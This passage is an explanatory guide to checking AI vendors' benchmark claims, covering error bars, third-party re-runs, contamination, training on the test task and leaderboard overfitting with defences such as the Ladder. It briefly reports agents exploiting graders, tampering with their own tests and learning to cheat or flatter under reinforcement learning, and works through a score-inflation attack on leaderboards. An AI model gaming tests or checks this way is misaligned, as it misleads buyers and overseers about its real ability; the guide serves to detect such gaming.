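# How to check AI performance claims and detect benchmark gaming by vendors

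## What does an AI performance claim assert, and how can it mislead?

An AI performance claim is a vendor's statement that a system reaches a given score or success rate on a stated kind of task. Most of these claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critiques of benchmarking, reports that chief executives cite benchmark results to shareholders, buyers use them to choose products, and the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Vendors therefore have good reason to want high scores. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

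Gaming a test means raising a score in ways that do not improve the ability the test's designers set out to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Spending money on a test is not gaming. Outsiders who suspect gaming seldom get to inspect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data, but they can examine the system's answers, logs and results in real use. Behavioural analytics means judging a system from such records, without relying on its weights or the vendor's word. The first step is to work out what the vendor claimed.

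### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a vendor announces that its coding agent "solves 90% of 500 coding tasks". The number of tasks matches SWE-bench Verified, which was for some time the best-known coding benchmark, though OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. In each SWE-bench Verified task, an agent must fix a reported bug in an open-source Python project. The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to assess the claim.

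The system in the claim, "its coding agent", is a particular version of a model, running at a particular reasoning-effort setting on some company's computers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from an international network of government AI bodies, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may allow shorter inputs or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money.

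A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and time limits. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so the 90% measures the model and harness together. Evaluators can also have the harness keep a transcript, which is a step-by-step log of what the agent read, wrote and ran during a task.

A performance claim also depends on the scoring rule. SWE-bench counts a fault as repaired if the agent's patch passes a set of automated tests. This takes little effort and is consistent, but a patch that no maintainer would accept can still pass.

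The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a reported success rate. Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt per task, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 54% chance of solving each task on a single attempt has a pass@3 of about 90% if the attempts are independent, because 1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90. The gain is smaller in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty. A customer who can't tell which attempts succeeded still gets a success rate of only 54%.

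The last element is the population of real tasks that the 500 are supposed to represent. Buyers want a coding agent that can do more than repair 500 old faults whose solutions are already public. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, observing that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics but care little about its score on any particular test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) went further in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that a finite set of tasks, chosen by particular people for particular purposes, cannot stand in for general ability. Even if one doesn't accept that stronger argument, a claim about "coding" covers more than any list of coding tasks.

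Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows the inference from a score to a decision. A model does well on a benchmark, a company builds a product on the model, professionals review the product's output, and a manager relies on the reviewed work. Good evidence for each step is not enough to support the whole inference, because each study may have measured a different object under different conditions. In Reynolds's example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, based on how they had built the tools. A later evaluation, with its methods fixed in advance, measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The most direct evidence on such a claim would be a live outcome, a result from real use such as a resolved customer request or a code change that a maintainer accepts.

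### How much of the score is luck?

Even a scrupulous vendor's 90% is partly an accident of which tasks the benchmark contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the score on the pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it is

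SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For 90% on 500 tasks this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval: 90% plus or minus 2.6 points, or roughly 87.4% to 92.6%. If an evaluator drew a fresh 500 tasks many times over and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool score.

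Whether this is the right interval depends on the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of similar questions. A vendor that claims only benchmark accuracy can ignore the uncertainty from sampling questions and account only for variation between runs, but the claim then covers nothing outside the 500 tasks. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

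For the wider claim, a margin of 2.6 points is probably too small. The formula assumes independent tasks, but the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between sources. The median ρ across 129 public submissions to the benchmark was 0.034. With about 42 tasks per repository, even this small value gives a factor of roughly 1.5, which increases the margin from 2.6 points to about 4. This rough calculation treats the repositories as equal in size. Because they are not, the true margin for generalising to other repositories is likely wider still.

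Scores on some other benchmarks are less precise. On school mathematics problems generated from templates, Qiu found that scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

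The usual 95% interval is also less reliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of systems with known success rates and found that with 100 questions the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100% in that case.

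Comparisons between systems need the same care. In an example Miller invents, one of two models leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 questions, and the other leads by 3.1 points on a test of 164 questions. The first lead is statistically significant, but the second could easily be noise. The statistics are not difficult, yet the paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, says evaluators have largely reported scores without error bars.

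### Testing a claim

An interval describes the uncertainty in a score, but someone who doubts a claim wants to test it. If a buyer writes 100 new tasks of the same kind and the agent solves 84, does that refute the claimed 90%?

The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it could refute, is that the agent's true success rate on such tasks is 90%, as the vendor claims. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as bad as the buyer's if the null hypothesis is true. For 84 or fewer successes in 100, it is about 0.04. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this buyer would narrowly reject the claim. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is true, because its calculation assumes the claim is true.

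A false alarm is the rejection of a true claim. At a threshold of 0.05, a buyer who tested 100 accurate claims should expect up to five false alarms, so a rejection alone does not prove that a company made a false claim. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false claim, and it depends on how far the claim is from the truth. If the agent's true rate is 85%, the buyer's 100 tasks will produce 84 or fewer successes, the result needed to reject the claim, only about 43% of the time. A test this small will therefore miss a five-point exaggeration more often than not, and passing it is only weak evidence for the claim. With 500 new tasks, the power rises to about 95%.

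The calculation above treats 90% as an exact promise. If the vendor says only that the agent scored 90% on its own 500 tasks, that figure also has a standard error, and the buyer must compare two uncertain numbers. By Miller's formula for separate samples, the standard error of the six-point gap is 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the gap then includes zero, so the buyer can no longer conclude from the 84 successes that the gap is more than chance.

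### Misleading numbers that are not luck

More tasks shrink the effect of chance. They do nothing about most of the other ways in which a true-looking number can mislead:

- By chance, the system gets a favourable draw of tasks or a good run.
- The model has trained on the benchmark's own questions or answers, which is contamination, or the vendor has tuned it to the test distribution, the topics, format and style the benchmark draws on.
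- The vendor tests several versions or settings in private and publishes only the best, a practice known as hidden selection.
- During the run the agent finds the answers or exploits a flaw in the grader, and so earns a cheated pass, a task that counts as solved although the agent did not do the work it was meant to test.
- The vendor tests one system and sells another, a charge that Meta faced in 2025 over the version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard.
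- The tasks are unlike the ones customers have.

In most of these cases the vendor did get 90% and could produce the records to prove it, but the reader draws a wrong conclusion from the number.

Social scientists described this problem long before language models existed. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law in its familiar form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under Campbell's law, formulated by the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's own example was school achievement tests. NIST's draft framework for evaluating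 AI systems now applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks, and Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, advises companies that receive impressive results from a vendor to ask whether those results are evidence about their own intended use.

These laws describe a tendency that is sometimes weak. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where entrants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same public test set. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning improvement on that test set alone. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, reports that rankings of image-recognition models carried over well from one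 dataset to another, although the absolute scores did not. Rankings can therefore help a buyer choose between two products, but they don't support a promised score of 90%. Hardt also thinks rankings are becoming less reliable. Today's models train on huge crawls of the web, nobody outside the vendor knows what was in them, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

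### Inflation is easier to show than intent

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of a benchmark's tasks but only 70% of several hundred new ones, and independent checks confirm that the new tasks are no harder and that the system is the same. This is strong evidence that the benchmark score was inflated, but poor evidence of fraud. The same drop would follow whether the vendor deliberately trained on the answers or an automated web crawl added them to the training data without anyone noticing.

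An honest team can inflate its model's score even when no test answers have leaked. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains how this can happen when a team tests its model on held-back data, adjusts the model based on the score, and tests again. After the first adjustment, the model depends on the test data, so the score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. NAAIMES describes a similar practice, adjusting prompts and settings on the same data used for the final result, as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another that the evaluators have not looked at.

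Training can have the same effect even if nobody decides to cheat. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, optimizes for imperfect metrics such as benchmarks and task-completion rates, and that this produces cheating and overconfidence. The piece is an opinion essay and doesn't report an experiment. But if he is even partly right, a transcript of an agent tampering with its own tests doesn't establish whether anyone at the company wanted it to.

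A vendor's intent may not matter to a buyer, since an agent that solves 70% of tasks is worth the same either way, but it may matter a great deal to a court or regulator. The useful evidence of intent is usually inside the company: messages between staff, records of discarded runs, and what managers knew when they approved the announcement.

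## Do vendors' scores hold up when someone else runs the test?

The simplest way to check a reported score is for someone else to give the same system the same questions, but few scores are checked this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

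Two companies may publish the same score when only one of them ran the test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that AI companies published with their new models that September. Anthropic and Google both reported a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5, but Google had copied the figure from Anthropic's announcement. In 22 of the 40 reports, developers took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

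### Eight scores that agreed

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. It included one model per developer, the best performer it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

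| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

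Epoch used a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch's own score. For GPT-5 this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 ≈ 0.55, with a p-value of 0.59. None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

That is a fair reading for this benchmark, but the p-values make the agreement look stronger than it is. With standard errors of two to three points, the test would reject a published score only if it differed from Epoch's by roughly four to six points. Because the developers and Epoch used the same questions, a test based only on the variation between runs would suit the comparison better and could detect smaller gaps. The gaps themselves are better evidence of agreement, since they average 0.7 points and in two of the eight cases the developer published a lower score than Epoch found.

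### A larger comparison finds a larger gap

*About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) describes a wider comparison, made during a fellowship at the research programme SPAR. Donahue matched developers' reported scores with those from independent evaluators and obtained 194 usable pairs. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

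The project's methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, illustrates the method with a model that scored 83.7% according to its developer and 83.5% in an independent test. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average gap is 5.0 points. The distribution has a long tail of large gaps, so many pairs of scores may agree closely while a minority raises the mean.

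There are other reasons to treat Donahue's figure with some caution. The project used a language model to help match model names, benchmark versions and test settings across the sources, and its own audit lists 27 methodological issues. If a developer ran its model at a higher effort setting than the outside evaluator did, and the matching missed this, the resulting difference in scores would count as over-reporting.

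Reuel and colleagues also found that scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation (51.9%). The share was only 7.2% across all pairings of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party. The threshold doesn't allow for chance differences, and neither figure shows whether the developer's score was higher.

### Two large disagreements

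When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems that Epoch had built with OpenAI's funding (Fortune, 2025). Epoch's own test of o3 in April 2025 gave about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance does not explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the formula for separate samples gives a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290), or about 3.7 points.

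Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power per problem, or an easier set of problems. The change of problems is unlikely to be the full explanation. A score of 25% on the first set of 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the later set of 290 kept all 180, those 45 would give o3 a score of 16%, even if it failed every problem that Epoch had added.

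The model had changed too. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a different benchmark, that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December and had less computing power available when answering (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). Epoch's 10% therefore doesn't show that the 25% was false when OpenAI announced it. But anyone who used the December figure to predict the released model's score in an outside test would have been badly wrong.

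The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for the model with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% using its own harness.

The other large disagreement concerns the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic claimed a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not work out which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and other details. Epoch's comparison of eight leading models doesn't include this one, since Anthropic's entry there is the later and stronger Opus 4.1. The close agreement in that table therefore doesn't extend to every score these developers have published.

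### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Some of an evaluator's small choices affect scores much more than others. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than Epoch saw when it repeated the test with one setup. This suggests that the prompt probably matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests. But weaker models could lose many points on formatting alone. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because Epoch's scorer gave no credit for answers in the wrong form.

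Two honest scores can also differ because a developer may ask the model each question many times and submit the most common answer, while an outside tester asks once. Epoch found no evidence of this in its eight-model comparison. With agents, the choice of harness alone can change a score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

Time limits can also make a score hard to interpret. When ARC Prize ran o3 at its highest effort setting, the model returned answers to 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. Neither number is a good estimate, because tasks that finished early tended to be easier and a timeout doesn't show that the model would have failed. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

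Infrastructure failures can lower a score as much as a model's own mistakes can. The Decoder, citing Epoch's data, reports that the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some companies' servers and below 40% through others. Some servers rejected requests or cut answers short, and Epoch scored persistent errors as failures in that experiment. In an early FrontierMath run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch had to mark 21 of 290 problems wrong because the requests kept failing. The recorded score was 10%, but it would have been 17% if the model had solved all 21.

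Leaving out questions usually matters less. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI uses 484, because the others do not run reliably on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even if a model solved every other task and none of the 16, the difference would be only 3.2 points.

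Most of these technical failures lower the score. An outside evaluator who sets up a model badly will therefore make the developer look dishonest, and the 5-point average in Donahue's data could partly come from such mistakes. For example, when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, model scores rose significantly.

Sometimes a vendor reports a lower score for its own model than a competitor does. On AutomationBench, Anthropic published 26.9% for its Opus 5, while Meta published 50.3% for the same model. Marie attributes such differences to the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring.

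An evaluator who wants to separate these causes from inflation should run the test first with the vendor's settings and then with standard ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, shows why both runs are useful. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's claim held up, but only with a setup that readers of the headline number would not have guessed.

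Forlini also found that OpenAI changed several figures after publishing the announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. An outsider should therefore save a dated copy of the claim before testing it.

Outside testers often cannot copy a vendor's settings because the vendor has not published them. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and a third party. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the third parties' entries contained only 16.6% of them.

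### Products with no public benchmark

Many vendors make claims without naming a benchmark, so an outsider has to build the test as well as run it. The legal research tools in Reynolds's example are the best-documented case. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's approach reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database and gives the documents it finds to a language model. Neither had published evidence for its claims.

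For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to three of these tools and checked the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three still hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model the researchers also tested.

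How much this damages the vendors depends on what "hallucination" means. The 2024 preprint *Hallucination-Free?* counts an answer as a hallucination if it is factually wrong or cites a source that does not support it. LexisNexis could defend its promise under a narrower definition, since its links did lead to real documents, but that would make the promise nearly useless. When the researchers asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, one tool returned a real case by someone else. A working link to that case would do little to help a lawyer who relied on the answer.

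The researchers registered their questions in advance, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad. They deliberately included hard material, such as overturned cases and questions with false premises, so a law firm with more routine questions might see fewer errors. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the team had released its first results.

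These rates are out of date. The original evaluation ended in April 2024, and LexisNexis soon released a second version of its tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study also predates Lexis Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). A buyer of either product would need a new test.

### What a successful re-run leaves open

A faithful re-run repeats any faults in the test. Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Model rankings stayed similar, but all scores rose (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Even a careful re-run of the old version would therefore have confirmed a score that was too low.

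A re-run also won't reveal gaming built into the model. If a model learned the answers in training, or its developer tuned it to the style of the questions, it will score as well for an independent evaluator as it did for the vendor. Donahue's project lists this among its limitations, and it also applies to Epoch's eight close matches.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on both public and non-public benchmarks. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, a public test, to rule out errors in its own setup. DeepSeek scored 90% on that test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on the non-public tests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%.

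On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about as capable as American models released two months before it. On CAISI's suite, which CAISI chose before the results were in, it performed like American models released eight months before it. Tuning the model to well-known tests would produce this pattern, but so would an honest developer reporting the tests that suited its model best.

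## How does tuning to a known test raise a score?

The tuning that might explain DeepSeek's results can take many forms, from plain cheating to preparation that most researchers accept.

### From cheating to preparation

The crudest method is to train the model on the test's questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, write that all researchers can agree test data should never appear in the training set. They add that methods for detecting what a model has trained on partly succeed at best.

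Training on reworded test questions is harder to catch. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts, points out that a developer who screens training data by searching for text that also appears in the test will miss paraphrases.

A developer can also write new tasks in the style of the test, such as thousands of synthetic bug reports that resemble those in SWE-bench without copying any of them. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* a common assumption that developers who score highly on SWE-bench do something like this, and argue that the effect is similar to memorisation.

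Some developers check training tasks for overlap with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check can find copied or reworded questions, but it doesn't remove training tasks that share only the test's format and general style.

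On some leaderboards the public supplies the questions, and vendors whose models take part can collect them and train on them.

In the least visible practice, a team tries several designs, scores each one on the benchmark and keeps the best, without putting any test material into the training data. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google and Meta used extensive experiments of this kind to choose the training data for Gemma and Llama 3. The practice is older than chatbots. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites the example of Facebook's language model RoBERTa, whose developers kept the version that did best on a validation set and then reported results on the same set.

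### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, short of training on the test data itself. For example, the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training data to look more like question answering.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models (models without later training as chatbots) on two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

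A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the score, C is the computing power used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention practices of this kind, and 0 for older models. θ, the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

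The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, which means training them further on a narrower set of data. Every model received the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after this practice, so it had not erased real differences between models. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse by fine-tuning only the older models, which gained an advantage over their untouched versions similar to the one newer models had shown. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups.

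The researchers' best evidence that the newer models had not simply memorised questions comes from changing the format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method is to check which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no advantage over older ones in this format. When the researchers listed the four answers as options, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. When they removed the options from MMLU, the newer models lost their advantage on it. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice without knowing more.

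Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings, so a buyer who distrusts the scores can't assume the order is right either. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved by 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia models. Afterwards, none of the three families did better than expected for its computing power.

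Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend that benchmarks routinely give every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. Outsiders can do this only if the vendor allows them to fine-tune the model and suitable practice data exists. The resulting score describes the fine-tuned model rather than the one on sale, so a company that plans to use a product as it comes still needs to know how the unmodified version performs on the company's own work.

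### What a leaderboard's own data is worth

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Vendors can partly prepare for it, even though users can ask anything, because some prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. Vendors see more of the prompts if their models appear often or if they test private variants. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them.

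Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by fine-tuning the same small model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

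| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 500 prompts, a 26-point gain cannot be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The team did not optimise the training, so a vendor that tried harder might gain more.

The flat scores in the MMLU column are weaker evidence than they seem for Singh and colleagues' view that the gain was specific to the Arena. We wouldn't expect practice at pleasing chat users to improve scores on a test of knowledge, and the 70% model may really have become better at chat. A test on prompts from a different group of users would have been better evidence. The judge was a language model, and its choices may differ from people's. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The experiment shows how much a vendor could gain from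 this data, but it doesn't show that any vendor trained on it.

### Overfitting through feedback alone

A contestant can raise a score without seeing any answers, using only the scores of earlier attempts. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers, and contestants may submit as many answer sheets as they like. One contestant, who knows nothing about the subject, does the following:

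1. Fill in 101 sheets by tossing a coin for each answer. A sheet gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8.
2. Submit all the sheets, and reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below half. A sheet with 488 right answers becomes one with 512. Scores typically lie about 0.8 × 15.8 ≈ 12.6 away from 500, so the average sheet now has 512.6 right answers. On any one question, each sheet is right with a probability of about 0.513.
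3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 101 sheets. On average about 51.8 of the votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The vote succeeds when at least 51 are right, which happens about 60% of the time.

The combined sheet therefore scores about 60% on this test. On any other test, the same procedure would score 50% without feedback from that test. Submitting the best of the 101 sheets would give about 54%, so most of the gain comes from combining many small hints.

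In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here. They prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Short tests are much easier to exploit, so with 101 sheets, reversing the low-scoring ones would give about 71% on a 200-question test.

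An honest team collects hints in much the same way when it keeps every change that raises its score. Google Research warns that this can eventually make a company's internal benchmark unreliable.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, has the leaderboard's organiser show a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the organiser shows the old score again. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, which is about 22 questions in the example above. Only two or three of the 101 random sheets would typically change the displayed score, so the contestant would have almost nothing to combine.

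With k submissions, the possible error grows with √k under ordinary scoring, but no faster than the cube root of log k under the Ladder. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 and the cube root of log k by about 1.26. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later proved a better guarantee for a version of the Ladder with added randomness.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Ordinary scoring soon gave badly inflated results, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed, so the protection had little effect on honest contestants. The Ladder is weaker if one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test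 data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which protects data that a team has held back to check its own work. The team sends each model to a program that compares its scores on the training data and the held-back data. Suppose the program's threshold for the gap between the scores is one point. If the scores are 90% and 89.6%, the program returns only the 90%, and the team learns almost nothing about the held-back data. If they are 90% and 82%, the program returns the 82% with a little random noise and counts this against a fixed limit on such answers. Once the limit is reached, the program stops answering. It also adds noise to the comparison itself, so that no single example can much affect what the team sees.

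A team can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the formal guarantee requires a very large test set. With the constants in the main theorem, a team would need about 5.5 million held-back examples to get 100 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one question that exposes overfitting. The method may work well with far fewer examples, but without that guarantee.

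Both methods need someone to keep the answers secret and control the feedback. Neither can stop a vendor that has downloaded a public benchmark from scoring its own model as often as it likes.

### Why years of reuse did little harm

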